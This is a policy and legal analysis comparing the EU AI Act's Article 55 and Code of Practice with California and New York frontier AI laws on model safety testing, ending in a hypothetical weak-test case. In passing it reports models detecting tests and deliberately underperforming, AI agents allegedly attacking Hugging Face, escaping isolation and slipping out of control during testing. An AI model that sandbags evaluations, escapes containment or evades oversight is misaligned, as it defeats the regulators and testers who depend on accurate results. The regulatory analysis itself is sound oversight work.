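
Point (b) requires the provider to "assess and mitigate" possible systemic risks. The duty to assess is management-based, while the duty to mitigate is closer to a general duty, because it concerns the ultimate risk and lets the provider choose the precautions. A provider that studied a serious danger carefully and did nothing about it would break the law, but the Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain. Points (c) and (d) cover incident reports and cybersecurity.

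Point (a) is harder to classify. A duty to carry out adversarial testing is, on its own, management-based. A fully standardised protocol would make the rule prescriptive, because it would specify who the attackers are, how long they have and what they try to achieve. AI testing has few settled protocols, so for now providers mostly design their own tests. The duty is therefore management-based, but with an outside standard of quality, since providers must be able to justify their tests by comparison with the best current methods.

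A "state of the art" standard stays useful longer than a named test because it still applies as methods improve. The disadvantage is that a provider can't be sure which uplift trial design the Commission would accept.

Article 9 of the Act sets a separate testing rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in border control or hiring. Providers must test these systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. For example, the provider of a hiring tool might decide that its error rates for men and women may differ by at most two percentage points, and then test whether the tool stays within that limit. This is closer to performance-based regulation because the system must meet a limit fixed before the test, although the provider chooses the limit. Such a limit is more practical for a hiring tool, which has one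 main job, than for a general-purpose model. The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, and its August 2026 notice on the start of enforcement doesn't mention them.

### The Code's measures by kind

Article 55 takes up less than a page. The detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts wrote at the Commission's invitation and finished in July 2025. It sets out ten commitments on safety and security, with specific measures under each. The table sorts the measures that matter most for testing.

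| Part of the Code | What a signatory must do | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Measures 1.1 to 1.4 | Write a framework, follow it, review it at least every 12 months and give the regulator a full copy | Management-based, with prescriptive deadlines |
| Measure 2.1 | Identify the model's systemic risks, including four that the Code names | Management-based, with prescribed subjects |
| Measure 3.2 | Run evaluations that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing | Management-based, with an outside standard |
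| Measure 4.1 | Set measurable risk tiers and a safety margin | Management-based |
| Measure 4.2 | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Close to performance-based, but the signatory sets the limit |
| Measure 7.3 | Report methods, results and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | Prescriptive about the report |
| Measure 7.6 | Update the report at least every six months for its most capable models | Prescriptive, with exceptions |
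| Appendix 3.2 | Draw out at least as much from the model as likely attackers could | Close to performance-based, but for the test and not the model |
| Appendix 3.4 | Give evaluators adequate access, time and staff | Management-based, with a suggested figure |
| Appendix 3.5 | Use independent external evaluators, with two exceptions | Prescriptive about who tests |

### From framework to release decision

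A signatory's framework describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. It must state which events will trigger quick extra tests during a model's life, such as reaching a certain amount of training computation. It must also estimate when the company's models will reach the next risk tier. The yearly review covers whether the company followed the framework and whether the framework is adequate. The company must send an unredacted copy of the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approving it.

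Signatories can't leave out an inconvenient danger, because the Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios, gathers outside information, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The Code mentions benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies as possible methods but doesn't require any one of them in every case.

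The signatory then decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must define risk tiers by what the model can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin, because its testers may have missed some of the model's abilities, users may improve the model later and safeguards may fail.

Suppose a company treats biological risk as unacceptable once a model raises novices' success to 1.5 times the normal rate, and sets a safety margin of 0.3 (the figures here are invented). If a trial finds a rise to 1.3 times, the company must treat the result as 1.6 and hold the model back until it has reduced the risk.

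Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then assess the risks again. A framework that allowed release despite an unacceptable risk would therefore break the Code, whereas both state laws let the developer decide this in its own framework.

The company still sets the limit, as in HACCP. A model that doubled novices' success would fail at a company with a limit of 1.5 and pass at one with a limit of 3. But the company with the higher limit would have to justify it to the AI Office, and it would be awkward to argue that three times as many successful novices is acceptable.

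### What the AI Office sees

Before release, a signatory must write a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. The report must include all the evaluation results needed to understand the risks. It must also describe how testers ran and scored each test and how they drew out the model's abilities.

The random samples let officials read what the model wrote, but five may be too few to reveal a problem. Suppose that a test went wrong in 10% of cases because a safety filter was still on. The chance that five random samples would include at least one of those cases is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, compared with 99.5% for 50 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and this example suggests that it should do so routinely.

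The report must reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The company doesn't have to wait for approval either way, so officials may not find a weak test until after the public has the model.

Each new model needs its own assessment, and a company that deliberately changes an existing model in a way that undermines its earlier justification must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. These requirements matter because the six-monthly update alone would be too slow for companies that release several models a year. A company can skip the update if the model's abilities haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one.

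The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. A signatory has five days to report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which California's law didn't cover, seems to be such a breach.

### How good the tests must be

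Appendix 3 requires tests to give accurate results in the test setting, predict behaviour outside it and allow other researchers to reproduce the findings. These are ordinary scientific standards, but predicting behaviour outside the test setting is hard when models can detect tests.

Testers must use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to avoid underestimating the model and to reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. They must at least match what relevant attackers could get out of the model, and test it with the kind of tools it will have in normal use. A signatory could therefore hardly rely on a low score from a generic setup, like the standard one for ARC-AGI-3, if adapting the setup would raise the score.

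The rule is demanding, and evaluators may not be able to prove that they have met it, because an attacker might always do better.

The Code requires evaluation teams to have suitable expertise, shown, for example, by a doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years' relevant work. Teams also need enough computing power, support from engineers and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

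Testing teams must have enough time to design, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods. This is guidance, so a company that allowed 12 days wouldn't automatically break the Code, but it would need a good explanation, such as that the team was repeating a familiar automated test.

### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

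Signatories must test the model themselves and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially or be under its control. But the company chooses them, and the Code doesn't provide for a regulator to appoint or pay them, so they have some of the same reasons to be lenient as other private auditors.

One exception applies if the company can't find qualified evaluators after searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

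The other exception covers a model that is about as safe as an earlier "reference" model, or safer. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The benchmark condition is the most clearly performance-based part of the Code's testing rules, although it is a condition for an exemption and meeting it doesn't by itself permit release.

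This exception would be dangerous if it relied on a test that has reached its ceiling. For example, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 have almost identical top scores on ARC-AGI-3, and would have them even if GPT-6.2 were much more capable. The Code reduces this danger by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks, but somebody has to notice when a benchmark no longer qualifies. The exception also gives companies a reason not to try hard at elicitation, because it rewards low scores.

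After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the similar-model exception applies. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. Independent evaluators could then find flaws in a test that the company and its chosen evaluators both missed.

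### Why the performance indicators disappeared

Earlier drafts were much more specific. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) attached key performance indicators, or numerical targets, to many measures. For the most serious risks, they included:

- spending 75% as many engineering hours on elicitation as on the company's largest non-safety project
- making sure that 80% of the evaluations in a Model Report were state of the art
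- having 50% of those evaluations reproduced
- rerunning all relevant evaluations every six months.

These targets measured the testing programme rather than the model's safety. Most would have been easy to check, but some would have been easy to game. Suppose a company's largest project took 40,000 hours. Its target for elicitation would have been 30,000 hours, but the company could have halved that target by splitting the project into two equal parts.

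The target for state-of-the-art tests could have discouraged testing. A company with ten tests, seven of them state-of-the-art, would have scored 70% and missed the target. If it had dropped two of the other three, it would have scored 87.5% and met the target with less evidence.

Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* (2025) called many of the draft's commitments "overly prescriptive". It argued that a fixed share of engineering hours could lock in current methods and discourage companies from automating work such as red-teaming. This is a good objection, because a company that did the same elicitation in half the time would have looked worse on that measure. Microsoft also objected to giving external evaluators extensive time, computing power and access, which it said went far beyond current norms. This objection is weaker, because new safety rules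 often have to go beyond what companies already do.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators and said not to expect them in the final version. It tightened the reporting commitments instead. The draft also defended specific measures, arguing that providers need to know how to comply and that vague measures are easier to evade. To keep the Code from becoming outdated, it proposed referring to sources that change over time, such as standards, incident databases and official guidance. It also proposed recognising other methods that made models equally safe with less effort.

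Kroet (2025), in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code of practice*, reported that the technology sector was still worried. One industry paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), argued that external evaluation should be optional, noting that a recital in the AI Act's explanatory preamble allows either internal or external testing and that few qualified evaluators exist. The final Code kept external evaluation as the normal rule, with an exception for companies that can't find a suitable evaluator. That seems a reasonable answer to the shortage, because it gives companies a reason to look for evaluators and lets the market for them grow.

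Others thought the Code's drafters had conceded too much. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act were alarmed that assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary. The second draft had included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory must assess. In the final Code, companies must consider discrimination when they look for systemic risks, but it isn't one of the four risks they must always assess.

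Without the indicators, the Code relies heavily on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate". This leaves companies free to improve their methods, but officials must judge whether a company put enough effort into elicitation instead of comparing the hours it spent with a target.

Guidance can still add more detail. The Code already has one example, its measure on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The measure is general, but a company that adopts a listed set of arrangements, such as separating the head of risk from product development, counts as complying. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret these rules, with a detailed checklist. A similar list for uplift trials would work much like the FDA's non-binding guidance on HACCP.

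### Signing, not signing and future standards

Article 55 is binding, and providers may use the voluntary Code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence, so the Commission could accept that a company had signed in good faith and still find its tests too weak. A company that breaks the Code isn't automatically liable to a fine, because fines are for breaches of the Act. But a signatory that ignored Appendix 3 would find it hard to argue that its testing was state of the art.

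Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code of Practice, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta hasn't signed any of it.

A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Meta could design its own system or copy most of the Code without signing it. It could, for example, rely on the recital about internal testing to argue that it doesn't need outside evaluators, but it would still have a duty to test. A company outside the Code has more freedom but less certainty, because it has to persuade officials that its whole approach is adequate.

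The Code's role is also temporary. Article 55 lets providers rely on it until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the Commission has requested. Following such a standard gives a provider stronger legal protection than the Code does, because it creates a presumption of conformity, meaning the Commission must treat the provider as complying with the duties the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary.

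A standard could also change what kind of rule Article 55(1)(a) is in practice. If it specified the participants, comparison group and software for an uplift trial, most companies would probably follow it to get the legal protection, and the duty would become largely prescriptive. If it described how to plan and justify a trial, the duty would remain management-based. The second approach looks better while methods are changing fast, especially if revising a standard takes years. Standards bodies rely heavily on industry experts, so Hadfield's concern about who decides how much risk the public should bear would apply to any standard that set risk limits.

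### What the Commission can do

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists its main powers. It may:

- request information and documents
- obtain access to a model and evaluate it
- require a provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk
- in serious cases, have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model
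- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million figure is the higher one for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined 15% of its turnover.

The power to evaluate models makes the testing duty much easier to enforce, because officials can check a company's results against their own. They can also commission independent experts, whose access can include source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It is less clear whether the Commission could insist on training a copy of the model, as the evaluators did to recover hidden abilities in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues.

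The Commission also has the legal basis to act on what it finds. If a company carefully followed its own framework but used an outdated method, officials could argue that its evaluation didn't reflect the "state of the art" and so breached Article 55. The company could challenge this in the EU's courts, which have not yet interpreted that phrase for AI testing. The first cases will probably involve plain failures, such as a missing evaluation, because these are easier to prove than a poor choice of method.

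The AI Office may not have enough experts. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. If the safety team were split equally among ten providers, each would get fewer than four people, and those people also have other work. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. It can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The same notice announced a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies.

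### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses a company's practices and asks for improvements. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office has held these dialogues since 2025 and plans to use its formal powers where the dialogues aren't enough. The dialogues help officials learn how companies test, but the public learns little about what the office has accepted.

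The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

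The requests followed the summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but they were not accusations of lawbreaking. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes them as a preliminary step before a possible investigation. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission was in close contact with the companies involved in the incidents but gave no details.

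On September 11, Regnier went further and said that AI companies should "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No recall, fine or official evaluation of a model under these powers seems to have become public by early December. Four months is a short time for a new regulator to build a case, so the lack of public action isn't good evidence that the companies comply or that the Commission is unwilling to act. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

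### How developers' testing compares with the Code

The best evidence on compliance is in the Model Reports, which the public mostly can't read. Signatories must publish summaries of these reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

The Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. This shows that they have taken part, but not how good their tests are. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information. The Commission couldn't yet compel them to answer. The complaint wasn't only about safety testing, but it suggests that the dialogues alone weren't giving officials everything they wanted.

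Some published work comes close to the Code's standards. The Amazon uplift study by Gupta and colleagues, for example, used a comparison group and blind grading. But one study doesn't establish that Amazon tests every new model this way, or that it tests as carefully for the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control.

Companies' thresholds fit the Code less well, because the Code requires risk tiers to be measurable, while OpenAI and Anthropic leave the final decision to judgment. A company could satisfy the Code by stating which measurements would count as significant help to novices. If it said that it couldn't yet be that specific, as Anthropic does, the AI Office could accept this as an honest description of the science, or it could treat a threshold without a stated measurement as a breach of Measure 4.1.

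In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested the models without their safety filters, as Appendix 3 calls for. But the Code also requires companies to isolate models so that they can't escape, and to provide suitable security for riskier testing. An escape through a previously unknown software flaw doesn't prove that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate when it chose them, though the AI Office would have good reason to ask how the company had tested the environment before putting the models in it.

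## One weak test judged under the three laws

In a hypothetical case set in February 2027, when New York's law is in force, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue is about to release a new model in California, New York and the EU. It trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, so all three laws apply. To check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, two employees give it 60 multiple-choice questions about biology. They ask each question once, with ordinary settings and no tools, and don't involve an outside evaluator. The model gets 36 right, or 60%. The developer treats a score of 70% as a sign that a model may give novices significant help, so it decides the model is below its threshold and releases it.

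This test is weak even by the developer's own standard. It has only 60 questions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 72%, and the model's true score could be above the 70% line. Better prompts or more reasoning time might raise the score further. The questions also provide little evidence about whether the model could guide a novice through a failed experiment.

The five versions of the case below have the same test but different promises and public statements by the developer, which matter a great deal in California and New York and much less in the EU.

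### The European case against the test

Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to conduct and document adversarial testing. Nobody in this case tried to trick the model into giving dangerous help, so the European Commission's simplest argument is that the developer did no adversarial testing. The Commission would need the developer's records to prove this, and it can request them, but it would not need expert opinion on what good testing involves. The argument is equally strong whether or not the developer has signed the Code of Practice.

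If the two employees had also spent an hour on improvised red-teaming, the Commission would have to argue that the testing wasn't good enough. That argument is easier to make against a signatory of the Code. The Code allows quick automated tests during a model's life that don't meet its full standards, and the 60 questions could count as one, but a signatory must complete a full assessment before release. In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues list large enough samples and repeated runs under different conditions among the signs of an accurate test, and the 60-question test had neither.

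The lack of an outside evaluator is even easier to prove, because a signatory that uses none must explain in its Model Report which exception applies. The developer might instead rely on a recital that accepts less advanced methods where they can "conclusively" rule out a risk. That argument could work for a model that did no better than guessing after serious elicitation, but a score of 60% with hardly any elicitation rules out very little.

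If the developer had not signed the Code, the Commission could cite it as evidence of what careful companies do, and the developer would reply that the Code is voluntary. Whether or not the developer had signed, Article 101 of the Act allows a fine only for intentional or negligent violations. A large developer would find it hard to claim that it did not know about red-teaming.

### A promise of "appropriate testing"

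Suppose the developer's framework promises only "appropriate testing" for biological risks. California's Attorney General could argue that this phrase is too vague for the framework to count as a "compliant document", and also that the 60 questions weren't appropriate testing, so the developer broke its own framework.

The second argument requires proof of what "appropriate" means, probably from expert witnesses and the developer's earlier tests. Another part of the framework might help, because *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires each large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". A court could reasonably read "appropriate" in light of those practices if the developer wrote that it follows them, but the argument is much weaker if it wrote that it merely considers them. The result is uncertain in either case.

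New York's attorney general has an easier case, because "appropriate testing" lacks the detail that the New York State Senate's S8828 requires. The document alone would prove the breach. This may be the easiest of the five versions to win in New York. But the penalty would be for the vague wording, which the developer could correct by describing its 60 questions precisely.

A signatory to the EU's Code would have trouble defending the same phrase. The wording might pass, because the Code requires the framework to describe testing only at a high level. But the Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practices, the state of the art or something more advanced. That definition does not automatically apply to a company's framework, but a signatory could hardly argue for a looser one. Article 55 does not require a non-signatory to write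 a framework, so the wording of one would matter little and the Commission would look at the test itself.

### Expert-led trials that never took place

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that experts will run trials with novices before every release, then releases a model without them. This is the clearest breach in California, and it is just as clear in New York. Both laws penalise a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The attorney general needs to prove only that the developer made the promise and released the model without keeping it. Neither law requires proof that the developer meant to break its promise or that anyone was harmed, although a deliberate breach might lead to a larger penalty.

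Outsiders might even be able to detect the breach, because an honest transparency report would not mention any trials. If the report claimed that the trials had taken place, the developer would have made a false statement as well as broken its promise.

The case becomes much harder if the promise has conditions. Many developers would presumably write that they will run expert-led trials "if initial tests suggest significant capability". The 60 questions would then be the initial test, and the low score would release the developer from its promise to run the better trials. The attorney general would have to argue that such a poor test didn't count as an initial test, which brings back the dispute about the test's quality. OpenAI's argument over GPT-5.3-Codex also depended on whether a condition in its framework applied.

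In the EU, a signatory that skipped the trials would break its commitment to implement its framework. At its next review, it would also have to record the failure, the reasons for it and any plan to prevent another. A non-signatory's broken promise is useful evidence, because the developer evidently once thought the trials were needed, but it isn't in itself a breach of Article 55.

The state laws can therefore be stricter than the EU's. A non-signatory that skipped its promised trials but ran excellent red-teaming and automated tests instead would still have broken both state laws, though the Commission might not object.

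### A false claim of thorough testing

In this version, the framework accurately describes the 60 questions, but the developer announces that it has tested the model "thoroughly" for biological risks, which its staff know is untrue. The ban on misleading statements, which New York copied from California, applies to this announcement.

An attorney general would have to prove that the claim was false or misleading in a way that mattered. "Thoroughly" is vague, so the developer could call it an opinion. A specific lie, such as "independent experts tested the model for a month", would be much easier to prove. The state would have a stronger case if staff had written to each other that the test was superficial.

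The developer might invoke the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith by arguing that the person who wrote the announcement believed it, even though the testers knew it was false. The statutes don't specify whose knowledge counts, or which side must prove good faith. But it would be hard to call the statement reasonable if its author never asked the testers what they had done. The false claim is therefore a clear breach in principle, though proving it takes more evidence than proving that trials were missing.

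California's investigation of OpenAI shows how hard it can be to get that evidence. The state served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, during its inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on November 15 (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

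The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards during testing and failed to follow its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The inquiry did produce some new information, according to the complaint, including OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's allegations, and the case is only weeks old.

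The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws. The older laws also let the state seek a court order to change a company's conduct, whereas SB 53 allows only a civil penalty. In the hypothetical case, Bonta could likewise use both SB 53 and the older laws, since SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. S8828 also leaves existing remedies in place in New York.

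Article 55 doesn't cover public claims about testing. But a signatory that repeated the claim in its Model Report would break its commitment to describe how it ran the tests. Officials would also see from the report's random samples that the "thorough" test consisted of multiple-choice questions. A non-signatory doesn't have to file such a report, but Article 101 allows the Commission to fine any provider that gives misleading information in reply to a formal request.

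### A framework weakened the week before release

Suppose the developer's framework promised expert-led trials, but a week before release the developer replaced them with the 60 questions and published the revised framework. It explained that the trials took four months and added little to what quicker tests showed.

This is probably lawful in both states, because the developer published the change and its reasons in time, and neither law requires the reasons to be good ones. An attorney general would have to find some other breach:

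- **The reasons were false.** If internal messages showed that the developer valued the trials and dropped them only to beat a rival's launch, the published explanation could be an illegal misleading statement.
- **The developer had already broken the old promise.** If the old framework required trials before extensive use inside the company, and staff had used the model for months, changing the framework later shouldn't erase the breach.
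- **The developer ignored its own procedure for changes.** Both laws require a framework to describe how the developer updates it. If this one promised that the board would approve every change and the board never saw it, the developer failed to comply with its framework.

The last of these gives developers a reason to keep their procedures for changes simple, which makes it easier to lower a standard quickly.

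A Code signatory has less freedom because it must keep its framework at least state of the art. It can drop an outdated test, but replacing expert trials with 60 questions would be hard to justify. It must also give the AI Office a record of how and why it changed the framework.

Changing the framework one week before release might be a separate breach. The Code requires a signatory to finalise its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. That deadline is in the measure on creating a framework but not in the one on updates. The AI Office could argue that such a late change defeats the deadline's purpose, but the text doesn't settle the question. For a non-signatory, the change is only evidence that it knew of a better method.

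### An honest test far below common practice

In the last version, the framework describes the 60 questions in detail, and the developer runs them exactly as described and publishes the results without exaggeration. Other large developers use red-teaming, outside evaluators and long expert trials.

The developer seems to have complied with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because its framework is complete, it followed the framework and it told the truth. Both legislatures wrote in their opening findings that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care", but neither turned that into a duty to test well. California's attorney general could ask a court to interpret SB 53 liberally, as the act instructs, but the court would have to add a testing standard that the legislature left out.

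California's new audit laws wouldn't necessarily help. SB 813's companion, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An auditor who checked this developer against SB 53 would find that it had followed its framework.

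The suit against OpenAI includes a claim of public nuisance, which doesn't depend on a broken promise in a framework. The state might bring a similar claim against a developer whose testing endangers the public. But the claim against OpenAI follows real attacks on other people's computers. A claim over a weak biology test that had not yet led to any harm would be much harder to win.

In the EU, the developer's honesty doesn't excuse the weak test. The Code's glossary defines two levels of quality. "Best practice" means the methods that providers accept as the best available at the time, and "state of the art" goes beyond that. A test far below common practice doesn't meet even the lower level, so a signatory that relied on it would clearly have broken the Code. The Commission would still need to establish a breach of Article 55 to impose a fine.

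In a case against a non-signatory, the Commission would have to establish what the state of the art was in February 2027 and how far the test fell short of it. Other companies' Model Reports would be the best comparison, but confidentiality rules might make them hard to use openly against a rival. Published work, such as the Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues, would be easier to cite. The developer could reply that Article 55 refers to "standardised protocols" and that nobody has standardised trials with novices. This is a serious argument against requiring a particular trial, but it is a weak defence for asking 60 questions and doing no adversarial testing.

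The Commission could also test the model itself. Even if its experts got no dangerous help from the model, the developer could still have broken Article 55, which requires a proper evaluation whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous.

The EU and the two states differ most in this version. The developer has a good defence in California and New York but a poor one in the EU, whether or not it signed the Code. The table compares the rules that produce these results.

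| | California | New York | EU, Code signatory | EU, non-signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is testing itself ordered?** | No, but the developer must describe how it assesses its thresholds | No, but the developer must describe this in detail | Yes | Yes |
| **Who chooses the method?** | The developer | The developer | The developer, within the Code's standards | The developer, which must justify its approach to the Commission |
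| **Is there a minimum quality?** | No | No | Yes, the state of the art, with detailed requirements | Yes, the state of the art, without the Code's details |
| **Must the firm follow its plan?** | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the Code | No, because Article 55 doesn't require a published plan |
| **Who can retest the model?** | Anyone can test the public version, but SB 53 gives no agency access to others | The same, unless developers cooperate with the planned state testing centre | The Commission and its experts, plus independent evaluators after release | The Commission and its experts |
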